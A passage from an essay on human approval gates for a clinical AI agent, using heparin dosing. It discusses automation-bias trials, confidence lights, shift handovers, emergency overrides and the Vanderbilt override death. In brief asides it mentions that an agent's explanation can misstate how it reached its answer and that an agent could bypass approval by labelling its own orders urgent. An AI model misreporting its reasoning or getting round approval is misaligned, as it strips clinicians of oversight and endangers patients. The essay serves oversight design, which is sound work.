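One obvious remedy is to teach doctors how AI systems go wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training, including practice in evaluating AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Blinded assessors scored each physician's reasoning, including the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

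Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with partly faulty advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a margin of error from 8.3 to 19.7. The difference was probably larger in the three cases with faulty advice. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, it would average about 28 points in the faulty cases. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

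Every participant in the trial had received the training, so the trial does not show that the training was useless. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias and that experts have it too. Experience does seem to reduce it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45%, and it fell least among the most experienced.

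### Is it the machine or the wrong information?

One could object that the 14-point drop in the trial may have nothing to do with AI, because wrong information lowers anyone's accuracy, whoever supplies it. A doctor who hears a mistaken opinion from a respected colleague will also do worse.

The objection is correct about the trial's design. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes two groups, both of which received advice from ChatGPT. Testing whether the AI source made a difference would have required a third group that saw the same wrong advice under a consultant's name. However, the physicians had trained in judging AI output and could consult conventional diagnostic resources, so they had some means of catching bad advice.

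A different pair of experiments gives the objection some support. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat a series of imaginary patients with an imaginary drug. An AI had supposedly classified each patient as highly or only slightly sensitive to the drug. In the first experiment, 70% of patients who got the drug recovered, compared with 20% of those who did not, whatever their label. The physicians saw 60 patients and learned each outcome immediately, so they could have discovered that the labels were wrong.

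Most did not. The physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. They then rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 50. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

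Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier, similar study of members of the public, who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. In the first of the new experiments, physicians who thought the AI more reliable were no more likely to follow its labels. Both results suggest that people rely on a label because they have been given one, largely regardless of whether a machine produced it. The evidence is indirect, since the two studies tested different groups and the researchers did not compare an AI's label with a colleague's.

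The remedy depends on why the prescriber approves 12,320 units, although the reason makes no difference to the patient with the clot. If approvers place special faith in machines, a hospital could try to correct this by warning them about AI. If they tend to accept any plausible answer, whoever gives it, they need information that does not come from the agent.

*Human AI dyads need new evaluation models* reports that Rodman and Zwaan argue evaluations of language models should measure whether clinicians do better with an AI than without one. The Qazi trial cannot show this because it had no group working without AI. If unaided physicians would have scored 70%, even advice that was wrong half the time would have helped slightly. That comparison with unaided physicians is a fair way to judge an AI adviser that a doctor may consult. But a hospital installs a gate specifically for the cases in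 which the agent is wrong, so it also needs to know how approvers do in those cases alone.

### Warning lights

Qazi's group then tested whether an on-screen warning could protect doctors from bad advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy on medical tests, along with a percentage and a coloured light for each recommendation.

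Three AI models from different companies rated their confidence in the recommendation, and these ratings set the colour of the light. According to the trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green only if all three were 100% confident, and orange otherwise.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The margin of error ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be substantial or close to nothing. This gain is not directly comparable with the earlier 14-point drop because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT. The second trial tested the accuracy figure and the lights together, so it is unclear whether both are necessary. Its main score covered all six cases, so the gain alone is not a measure of how many more wrong recommendations the physicians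 rejected.

The planted errors may also have made the lights look more reliable than they would be in use. One of the three rating models was the same version of ChatGPT that had produced the recommendations. That model may well notice an error that researchers insert into its text, but it is less likely to notice its own mistakes, and models from other companies may miss some of the same ones.

On the heparin order, the lights would probably do harm. All three models would use the recorded weight of 154 kg, multiply it by 80 and calculate the same dose of 12,320 units. The prescriber would see a green light next to more than twice the correct dose. This kind of warning helps with mistakes in reasoning, but catching a mistake in the record requires checking it against another source.

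### What an approver needs in order to judge

An approver needs to see the data behind the proposal, and for heparin the patient's weight matters most. The table compares two possible screens for the same order and uses invented earlier weights.

| | Dose only | With weight history |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Heparin 12,320 units IV | Heparin 12,320 units IV |
| Calculation | Not shown | 80 units/kg × 154 kg |
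| Weight today | Not shown | 154 kg, typed in on arrival |
| Earlier weights | Not shown | 71 kg in May, 72 kg last year |

With the first screen, the prescriber can only judge whether 12,320 units seems like a lot. It is a lot, but it would be the correct bolus for a patient who weighed 154 kg, and he may have patients who do. The second screen shows him that the patient's weight has apparently more than doubled since May. He then only has to compare two numbers, which doesn't require a feel for heparin doses. People checking medicines or trains do better when they can match information than when they have to analyse it.

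The physicians in the imaginary-drug experiments also had the contradicting evidence on their screens, and it did not help them much. Their task was harder, because they had to keep track of outcomes over 60 patients and notice that two groups were doing equally well. The weight history shows the conflicting values on adjacent lines. Even so, the software should describe the conflict in words, for example "Recorded weight has risen by 83 kg since May". If the patient has never been to the hospital before, the software should display that there is no weight history and prompt for a new measurement.

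The approver also needs to know what else the hospital could do for the patient. For the child with ketoacidosis, a list of other illnesses that fit the symptoms might have prompted more physicians to think of diabetes, though nobody tested this in the study. A list of alternatives is less useful if the agent bases all of them on the same faulty data. For example, if the agent offers a full and a reduced dose of heparin, both calculated from 154 kg, both are overdoses. A more useful alternative would be the dose at the last recorded weight, which is 80 units/kg × 71 kg = 5,680 units. The agent's own summary of the case cannot replace this information, because a system's account of its reasons can leave out what matters or misstate how it reached its answer.

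It is less clear whether approvers should form their own view before they see the proposal. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Explanations written by a language model had a particularly strong effect on physicians. The order effect favours asking prescribers for a dose before showing them the agent's.

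But HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* describes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians gained more from AI when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made an initial judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

The two findings are compatible if people who have already committed to an answer are slower to change it. That reluctance protects the patient when the AI is wrong, but keeps the doctor's mistake in place when the AI is right. Since most AI systems in published studies are right most of the time, showing doctors everything at once would give better results on average, even if judging first caught more of the AI's errors. This explanation fits the results, but neither source tested it. If it is correct, a hospital should ask doctors to judge before seeing the AI's proposal only where a wrong order is much worse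 than a wrong refusal.

Software could also compare the two answers, so that neither the doctor nor the agent has to defer to the other. UCSF CODEX's *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx* describes a study that combined diagnoses which physicians and five language models had made separately for more than 2,000 written cases. Groups that included both physicians and models were the most accurate. For heparin, the software could release the order if the prescriber's dose and the agent's agree and hold it if they don't. But if two people and the agent all work from the same wrong weight of 154 kg, their doses will agree and the software will release the order.

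### When the agent is right and the approver refuses

Approvers can miss an error in an agent's order, but they can also refuse a correct one. As agents improve, a larger share of refusals will be of correct orders.

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers, Höper and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) describes MIRA, an AI agent that can evaluate a patient's record, order tests and prepare treatment decisions. MIRA worked inside a simulated hospital record system, where it could choose from more than 85,000 actions, including prescriptions and admissions. According to NDTV's *AI matches and even beats doctors in some medical tasks*, it correctly diagnosed 87.1% of more than 500 emergency department cases, compared with 78.1% for a panel of physicians.

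The researchers replayed real patients' cases after the fact, according to TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026). MIRA and the physicians worked from text, so a doctor who can see and touch a patient might do better than the panel did. A newer version of MIRA might do better too, since The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* notes that its base models are already outdated. The Next Web's *Two AIs just matched or beat doctors on diagnosis* reports that experts behind the work do not consider it ready for real medicine.

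Taking the two percentages at face value, suppose 1,000 patients arrive and a physician replaces each of MIRA's diagnoses with his own. The number of correct diagnoses falls from 871 to 781, so his supervision has cost 90 patients a correct diagnosis. Now suppose that he and MIRA make unrelated mistakes and that he always knows which of them is right when they disagree. They are then both wrong in only

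0.129 × 0.219 = 2.8%

of cases, and 972 patients get the correct diagnosis. Everything depends on his ability to tell whose answer to use, which is the same ability he needs at the gate.

Research across many kinds of task suggests that people are not very good at telling wrong AI proposals from right ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved on the people's results where people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* puts the gain at 0.46 and the loss at 0.54.

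An updated analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), found much the same with far more data. Across 1,955 comparisons, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. Results varied widely between studies, so a hospital cannot assume that its own gate will produce either result.

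There is less evidence from medicine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians using language models with clinicians working alone. Across two studies, clinicians using the models scored 4.88 percentage points higher on diagnosis and management. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

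Some wrong refusals come from algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because an algorithm gave it. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of an article in *JAMA*, reports that this aversion appears in 75% of studies on algorithmic advice and is strongest among highly expert decision-makers. Hospitals would naturally choose experts as approvers because they are more likely to recognise a bad order, but their aversion may also make them more likely to refuse a good one.

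### How many wrong refusals are too many

Let a be the share of the agent's proposals that are right. Approvers refuse a share p of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones. Suppose, to keep things simple, that refusing a wrong proposal always leads to the right treatment and refusing a right one always leads to the wrong treatment. The gate then improves matters only if

(1 − a) × p > a × f.

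The physicians reviewing messages fixed about a third of the errors, so this estimate uses one third for p. If the agent is right 87.1% of the time, like MIRA, the gate does more good than harm as long as approvers refuse fewer than about 5% of its correct proposals. If only one order in 200 is wrong, as in the invented heparin ward, the limit falls to about one correct order in 600.

That second figure is too strict for heparin, because approving an overdose is worse than refusing a correct order. A patient who gets 2.2 times the intended dose may bleed into the brain. If a nurse refuses a correct order, somebody will usually check it and send it again while the patient waits. If the overdose is 20 times as harmful as the wait, approvers can refuse up to 3.3% of correct orders before the gate does more harm than good. The hospital can raise that limit by making wrong refusals less harmful.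 A wrong refusal does little harm if the nurse presses "check the weight" and gets an answer in two minutes, but it may do a great deal if it cancels the treatment.

An agent's average accuracy is also a poor guide to whether a particular order is right. MIRA might well be better than the prescriber at choosing tests for a suspected clot and still have no information about the patient's appearance. The nurse can see the patient, so her refusal deserves attention when it is based on information the agent lacked, such as a reading of 70 kg on the scale. If she refuses only because the dose seems high, she may be repeating the agent's arithmetic with less practice. The software can prompt her for the reason. A new measurement should stop the order immediately, whereas a general doubt could go to a pharmacist for a quick recalculation.

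A hospital can find out how often its approvers refuse correct orders by reviewing a sample of refused orders and using the laboratory results and the patient's later course to judge whether each was right. Planted errors will not reveal this. Most hospitals would investigate an approved order that injured someone, but they are much less likely to investigate a nurse's refusal of a correct heparin dose unless the patient's clot gets worse during the delay.

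## Approvals across shift changes and handovers

A patient can be harmed even when the approvers judge the heparin order correctly, because each approval rests on what one person knew at the time. The drug may be given later, by a nurse who has never spoken to the approvers. Hospital staff change shifts at least twice a day, so requests will regularly be awaiting approval while the people who know the patient are leaving.

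No published study appears to cover approvals for an AI agent's actions across a shift change. The evidence comes from handovers between doctors, so applying it to an approval gate is an inference.

### Around seven in the evening

Suppose the agent proposes heparin shortly before the day shift ends at 19:00. Even if the software never loses an approval the way CrewAI's did, things can go wrong in four ways.

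An approval can become out of date before anyone acts on it. Suppose the weight is correct this time, the dose is 5,600 units, and both approvals are in by 18:50. The gate releases the order, but the day nurse is busy handing over. The patient vomits blood at 19:15, and the night nurse prepares the syringe at 19:30. Both approvals and the gate's final check were correct when they were made, but the gate stops checking once it has sent the order.

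If nobody answers before 19:00, the night doctor inherits the request. A doctor on night duty covers more patients, does not know most of them and has less supervision from senior doctors, according to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*. If the order is for 12,320 units, based on a weight of 154 kg, the day doctor might have found that weight absurd, having examined the patient that afternoon, but the night doctor has only seen the patient's name on a list.

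Approvers on different shifts may also each assume that the other did the checking. For example, a day prescriber approves a request at 18:56 and expects the nurse to weigh the patient. The night nurse opens the request at 19:04 and assumes that the prescriber, who spent the afternoon on the ward, would have noticed a wrong weight. Colleagues on the same shift can make this mistake too, but they can easily ask each other, whereas this prescriber is already on his way home. Having approvals expire after 15 minutes does not help, since the two approvals are only eight minutes apart.

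Finally, a refusal may not reach the next shift. The day nurse refuses 12,320 units at 18:50 because the weight looks wrong, and then forgets to mention it. The agent still finds a patient with a clot and no heparin, so at 19:20 it proposes the same order to somebody else. If each pair of approvers catches 77.7% of errors, as in the double-check trial, and starts afresh each time, the chance that three pairs in a row all stop the order is

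0.777 × 0.777 × 0.777 = 46.9%.

It is therefore slightly more likely than not that one of the three pairs releases the overdose.

### Structured handovers

The best-known programme for improving handovers is I-PASS, named after the five things it asks doctors to cover: illness severity, a patient summary, an action list, situation awareness (including plans for what might go wrong) and synthesis, in which the receiving doctor repeats the main points back. Starmer, Spector and colleagues introduced it among trainee doctors on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Their paper, *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), compares the six months before with the six months after.

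Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable injuries from medical care fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

Medication errors, however, hardly changed. They went from 12.0 per 100 admissions before the programme to 11.1 after it, a difference that could easily be chance. Diagnostic errors fell much more clearly, from 3.3 to 2.1. A heparin gate exists to stop medication errors, so the detailed results are less encouraging for a gate than the headline figure of 23%. One possible reason medication errors changed so little is that doctors hand over the plan ("she's starting heparin") but not every number behind it, so a wrong weight can go unnoticed even in an excellent handover.

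The study also had no control hospitals, and error rates did not fall significantly at three of the nine hospitals studied, even though handovers had improved. Randomised trials of handover methods are rare. *A Surgical Handover System for Patient Physiology and Safety* explains that staff move between teams and wards, so people trained in the new method soon end up working in the comparison group.

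Later studies provide stronger evidence of better handovers than of better patient outcomes. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handovers. Eight of nine quality measures were better 18 months after the programme began, but readmissions and complications such as blood clots did not change significantly. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* is more positive about the research since 2014 but leaves open whether experienced doctors will keep to the format.

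*Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes poor compliance as the most evident weakness of the I-PASS programme. It cites a 2016 study in which a structured electronic tool raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. This is encouraging for an authorisation gate, because its software already tracks open requests and could add them to the action list without relying on anyone's memory.

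### Anaesthetists who take over during an operation

A handover between anaesthetists partway through surgery resembles an inherited approval more closely than a ward handover does, because the incoming anaesthetist has to continue treatment that somebody else planned.

*Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reviewed 14 studies, the largest of which covered 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario. Among patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely to another, 44% died, had a major complication or returned to hospital within 30 days, compared with 29% of the others. After adjustment for differences between the patients and their operations, the gap was 6.8 percentage points (confidence interval 4.5 to 9.1).

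A randomised trial, *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch and colleagues, 2022), found no such harm. It assigned 1,817 patients at 12 German centres to have a complete handover or none. Death, readmission or a serious complication followed in 30% of the handover group and 33% of the other group. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 6.8 points fewer with a handover to 1.9 points more. That upper limit is below the Ontario study's lower limit of 4.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

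This is probably partly because long, difficult operations lead to both handovers and complications. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted 321 minutes on average, compared with 199 minutes for those without one. O'Reilly-Shah, Melanson and colleagues, in *Lack of association between intraoperative handoff of care and postoperative complications*, used 12,111 operations at two American hospitals to show how much this can affect the results. The table gives the extra odds of a complication when the senior anaesthetist changed.

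| Adjusted for | Extra odds with a handover |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% |
| Age, sex and general health | 51% |
| The same, plus length and complexity of the operation and evening or weekend start | 5% (could be chance) |

The Ontario researchers also adjusted for the length of the operation, so length cannot fully explain the result. But they did not know the time of day of each handover, and in an observational study the operations may differ in ways nobody recorded.

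The German handovers may also have been safer. According to Rethinking Clinical Trials, which summarised a talk by the lead investigator, the trial left out nights and weekends. The researchers told anaesthetists what information to pass on, though not how. Each operating room also had a supervising anaesthetist, who covered three or four rooms and may still have known something about the patient after the handover. In Canada, one physician typically looks after one patient directly, so more knowledge of the patient may be lost when that physician hands over.

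Zou and colleagues combined eight of the studies and concluded that handovers raise the risk of death or complications by 44%. That figure is hard to accept because 44% is also the highest of the main adjusted results in their own table, and six of the eight studies show an increase of 12% or less, or none at all. The average should be well below 44%. The evidence for harm is stronger in heart surgery, at least in one observational study. *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality* reports that 6.9% of Ontario heart patients with a handover died within 30 days, compared with 2.2% of those without. After statistical weighting, the risk of death was still nearly twice as high with a handover (hazard ratio 1.89).

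The trial is the best evidence on daytime handovers, and it suggests that changing the person in charge does not by itself make care dangerous. It offers little evidence about nights when the doctor has a queue of requests and nobody on the ward has met the patient.

### Handover notes written by AI

Hospitals are starting to use AI to draft handover notes. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a system that drafts the note section by section for several Taiwanese hospitals. It was built because nurses had been collecting, checking and copying the data by hand.

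Evidence on the quality of such notes is mixed and mostly comes from related tasks. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, blinded raters scored AI-written one-line summaries as more accurate, complete and useful than physicians' own, but nobody had used them to treat patients. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. The AI versions were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI versions, compared with 95.5% of the physicians'. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* tested whether AI models could pick out the important parts of invented handover conversations, but did not examine effects on staff or patients.

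Omissions are a particular worry for an authorisation gate, because a fluent handover note that leaves out the day nurse's refusal could mislead the night shift more than no note. The software should therefore copy open requests and refusals directly from the gate's log instead of relying on a language model to pick out the important ones.

An AI-written note can also make a wrong weight look better supported. If the model takes 154 kg from the record, the night doctor will see the same weight in the note and in the heparin order. She may think two sources agree, although both numbers come from the same typing mistake.

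### What the remedies cost

Every extra check adds to the prompts that people may already approve by reflex, but too few prompts can let an agent do irreversible damage, as *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) points out.

The comparison in the table assumes 100 heparin orders that each need two approvals, for a total of 200 prompts. All the numbers are invented, and a hospital could replace them with figures from its own log.

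| Remedy | What happens in 100 orders | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals expire after 15 minutes | 20 lapse before the second person answers, so the first must approve again | 20 |
| New approval when key data change | 3 change after both people have approved | 6 |
| Refusals recorded with reasons | 5 refusals, each with a short written reason | 0 |
| A named owner for each request | 8 are open at a shift change, and a colleague accepts each one | 8 |

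Short expiry makes the most work for approvers of the remedies here, and most of its prompts would show them nothing new. But it also covers changes that nobody has entered in the record, such as bleeding that a nurse has seen but not yet charted. The right time limit depends on how fast the patient's condition can change. It may be minutes for a new clot in the lung, whereas an approved change to a cholesterol medicine could probably wait until morning. *Approved Too Late* (2026), which studies approvals by an AI judge and not by clinicians, points out that earlier work mostly tracks whether information is fresh and seldom examines how long an approval based on it stays valid.

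Asking for approval again when key data change is better targeted, and the heparin gate already does this for the facts it stores with the order. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) describes software with a similar recheck that does more than compare the order with the hospital's current rules. Suppose a radiologist corrects the scan report at 19:10 to show no clot. A dose of 5,600 units is still right for a 70 kg patient and breaks no dosing rule, but the reason for approving it no longer holds.

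Bhadane and colleagues replayed 42 scripted non-clinical cases, in which 15 approvals became invalid after people or systems had given them. The software held 14 of the actions in time and had to compensate for one that had already taken effect. For heparin, compensating would mean giving the drug that neutralises it, which may come too late. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the replay shows how the design works but not how often approvals become invalid. They also do not claim that the design is better than others that check immediately before acting.

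The number of extra prompts depends heavily on which data count as key. If any new reading triggers another approval, routine pulse and blood pressure measurements could affect 60 of the 100 orders, which would add up to 120 prompts. It would be more sensible to use a short list of triggers, such as a large change in weight, a new sign of bleeding, a corrected scan or heparin that is already running. The software should check the same list again when the nurse scans the syringe at the bedside. This check would have stopped the 19:30 dose if somebody had charted the vomiting, and it adds no prompt when nothing has changed.

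Recording refusals is the easiest remedy and may reduce the number of approval prompts. If the day nurse selects "weight looks wrong", the software can block the same order until someone enters a new weight, so the night shift doesn't have to judge it again. A mistaken refusal could then block treatment the patient needs, so the prescriber on duty should get an immediate alert and be able to reopen the order after dealing with the reason for the refusal. Later approvers should see the refusal even if the gate hides approvals from them, because they can then start by checking the weight.

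If each request has a named owner, it is less likely to pass unanswered from one shift to the next. Before leaving, the day doctor would have to answer each open request, withdraw it or hand it to a named colleague who accepts it, ideally while both are still there to discuss the patient. Accepting a request should not count as approving the order. The rule could encourage a tired doctor to clear the list by approving everything just before the shift ends. To reduce this risk, the agent could hold non-urgent requests during the last half hour of a shift and send them to the incoming team after handover.

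Naming an owner does not prevent the misunderstanding between the prescriber who left at 19:00 and the nurse who approved at 19:04. Asking the nurse for today's reading from the scale would help more, because she has to get one whatever she believes the prescriber did. This needs no additional prompt.

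## Delay, emergency override and actions that cannot wait for approval

The nurse must be at the bedside to read the scale. If she is busy with another patient when the heparin request arrives, the authorisation gate holds the order and the clot goes untreated.

### When blocking an order does harm

The clearest evidence that a block can harm patients comes from a randomised trial that began at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006. In *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe how they and their colleagues tried to stop clinicians from prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding on warfarin much more likely. Pharmacists had been phoning prescribers to warn them. The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, almost all of them resident doctors, either to keep receiving these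 calls or to get an on-screen alert that blocked the order. Clinicians who thought a patient urgently needed the antibiotic could call the pharmacy or enter the one reason accepted on screen, which was to prevent a particular pneumonia.

After 57% of alerts, clinicians did not reorder the blocked drug within ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of equivalent cases in the phone group. The alert's effect on prescribing was largest in the first three months and then steadily declined.

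However, the alert disrupted the treatment of four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered it. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill and needed it to prevent infection, was not prescribed it. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the hospitals' ethics board still stopped the trial early. Before the trial, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the alert from the control group, because it was so sure the alert would work.

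The four patients were about one in 13 of the 52, though four is a small number. Strom and Schinnar could not say whether the alert did more good than harm, because that would have required reviewing what happened to the patients who received both drugs. Strom told HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that hospitals should use such blocks "extremely judiciously", and gave the example of a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. Isotretinoin treats acne, so blocking it would do her little harm, whereas a block may seriously harm a patient with a clot in the lung.

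### Heparin while the nurse is busy

Suppose the prescriber approves the heparin at 14:04, but the only nurse who could give the second approval is helping to resuscitate another patient. If the nurse is still there at 14:19, the prescriber's approval expires and the process has to start again.

Using figures from earlier sections, it is possible to estimate what the wait buys. If one order in 200 is wrong and a second check catches an additional 11.4% of wrong orders, the second approver stops one wrong order in every

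1 ÷ (0.005 × 0.114) = about 1,750.

If waiting for her adds ten minutes to each order, those 1,750 patients wait about 290 hours in total for each additional error she stops. Ten minutes will make little difference to most of them. The harm falls mainly on the few whose blood pressure is already dropping, so the average wait is a poor guide to whether a particular patient can safely wait.

The software can shorten the wait for approval before anyone needs an override. If the nurse has not answered by 14:09, it could send the request to a second nurse and to the on-call pharmacist. If nobody has answered by 14:14, or at any time if the patient is collapsing, the prescriber should be able to go ahead alone.

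### Emergency override

An emergency override is a recorded way to act without the normal approval when delay would be dangerous. Any clinician entitled to give the drug should be able to use it under their own name. The agent should not be able to use it, because it could then bypass approval by labelling its own orders urgent. The log should record the patient, the time, the person, the reason, the missing approval and exactly what the software released. A senior member of staff should review each entry within a day or so.

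The order an override releases matters as much as who can use it. If the prescriber just skips the nurse's approval, the software sends the agent's order for 12,320 units, and the patient gets the overdose a few minutes sooner. It would be safer for the override to discard the agent's proposal and offer a standard emergency order. For heparin, a fixed first dose of 5,000 units is a common alternative to calculating the dose by weight. It is close to the 5,600 units this patient needs, and a wrong weight cannot affect it.

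The nurse should still check the order afterwards. If she weighs the patient at 14:25 and reads 70 kg, she is too late to stop a bolus of 12,320 units, but a doctor may still be able to neutralise the heparin before the patient bleeds.

Overrides become routine because they are faster than approval and usually nothing goes wrong. If the second approver takes ten minutes and the override takes ten seconds, staff will gradually classify more patients as urgent. The log then fills up with ordinary cases and nobody has time to read it. Inspectors at another American hospital found no system to stop staff from taking out large doses of sedatives and opioids by overriding a drug cabinet's warnings and the requirement for a pharmacist's prior approval. The failure affected all 27 patient records they reviewed.

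A hospital can check whether staff are using the override to avoid waiting for approval by comparing how often each ward uses it with how many of those patients were unstable. If most were stable, the remedy is probably a quicker second approver, because a stricter rule about overrides would not remove the cause of the delay.

### The vecuronium death at Vanderbilt

The best-documented override death happened at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in December 2017. A doctor ordered 2 mg of Versed, a brand of the sedative midazolam, for a 75-year-old patient with a brain injury who was anxious about a scan. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, the nurse could not find Versed under the patient's name in the dispensing cabinet, a locked, computerised store of medicines on the ward. She used the cabinet's override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the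 list while talking to a trainee about another task. The drug was vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing.

PSQH's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reports that Vanderbilt had listed drugs of this kind as high-alert medicines but had no specific precautions for removing them by override. The nurse noticed that the vial held a powder, which Versed never does, and turned it over to read the mixing instructions without reading the name on the front. The television station WBIR reported that investigators also found that nobody monitored the patient after the injection. Staff moved the patient into the scanner and did not notice for some time that the patient had lost consciousness. The patient died the next day.

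The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that pays for older Americans' care, inspected the hospital without warning in November 2018. It declared "immediate jeopardy" and gave the hospital until 9 December to correct the deficiencies or lose its Medicare agreement, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS threatens to terminate Vanderbilt's Medicare contract after fatal medication error*. CMS accepted a corrective plan on 29 November, as Nashville Medical News' *Vanderbilt Comments on Patient Error, CMS Corrective Action Plan* (2018) reported. In the plan, the hospital denied that preparing it was an admission.

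An authorisation gate on the order would not have saved this patient, because the doctor's order was correct and two careful approvers would have been right to release it. The nurse made the mistake afterwards, at the cabinet, where the override let her skip a pharmacist's review for a patient who was anxious but not in danger. Simple changes to the cabinet might have stopped her. If it had required the first five letters of the drug's name, typing "VERSE" would not have brought up vecuronium. A prompt could also have required her to answer whether the patient was on a ventilator before the cabinet released a paralysing drug.

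Prosecutors later charged the nurse, and a court convicted her. AORN (2022), the American association of operating-room nurses, described a chilling effect on the profession and asked how many nurses would still report their own mistakes. An override log could create the same fear. A nurse who expects prosecutors to read it may hesitate to use the override when a patient needs it, or may borrow a colleague's credentials so that the log records the colleague's name.

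### When nobody can log in

Even a second approver standing next to the prescriber cannot approve an action when the system that checks badges and passwords is down. In July 2024 a faulty update to security software crashed Windows computers around the world, including many in hospitals. Ransomware attacks have left hospitals without their record systems for weeks.

If the approval gate fails, the agent should lose the ability to send anything, but clinicians should still be able to order heparin without the agent, on paper if necessary, with a second person signing next to the dose. This fallback only works if staff have practised it and the ward keeps enough of the drug within reach.

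The most dangerous moment may be when the system comes back after an outage. For example, the agent could propose a second heparin bolus for a patient with a clot because the dose given at 15:00 was recorded only on paper. The hospital should keep the agent from proposing drugs until someone has entered the paper records, and approvers should know which hours are missing from the electronic record.

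### Actions too frequent to approve

Many people with type 1 diabetes wear an automated insulin delivery system, which links a glucose sensor under the skin to an insulin pump. The software adjusts the insulin about every five minutes, up to 288 times a day. A proper second check also takes roughly five minutes, so approving every adjustment for one patient would take up all of a nurse's time.

Automated insulin delivery systems protect the wearer with fixed limits and alarms. A clinician sets a maximum rate beforehand. The software reduces or stops the insulin if glucose is low or likely to become low, and an alarm prompts the wearer to eat some sugar. If the sensor stops sending readings, the pump typically returns to a preset rate. In many systems, the wearer still confirms the large doses that go with meals, while the software makes the many smaller adjustments without approval.

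This works because each adjustment is small and later readings show whether it was a mistake. The heparin bolus is a single large dose that the software cannot correct afterwards. A sensor that reads too high can also make the pump give too much insulin, much as a wrong weight makes the agent order too much heparin. The rate limit restricts the harm this can do before the wearer notices symptoms and checks with a finger-prick test.

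Many hospitals already delegate some heparin decisions in a similar way. After the bolus, the patient gets heparin through a drip, and nurses adjust its rate by following a table that doctors approved in advance. Each change is modest, and a blood test a few hours later shows its effect. Letting a clinical AI agent take over those adjustments would be a much smaller step than letting it order the first bolus, because the nurses who make them now already follow a table.

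### Dose limits and barcodes

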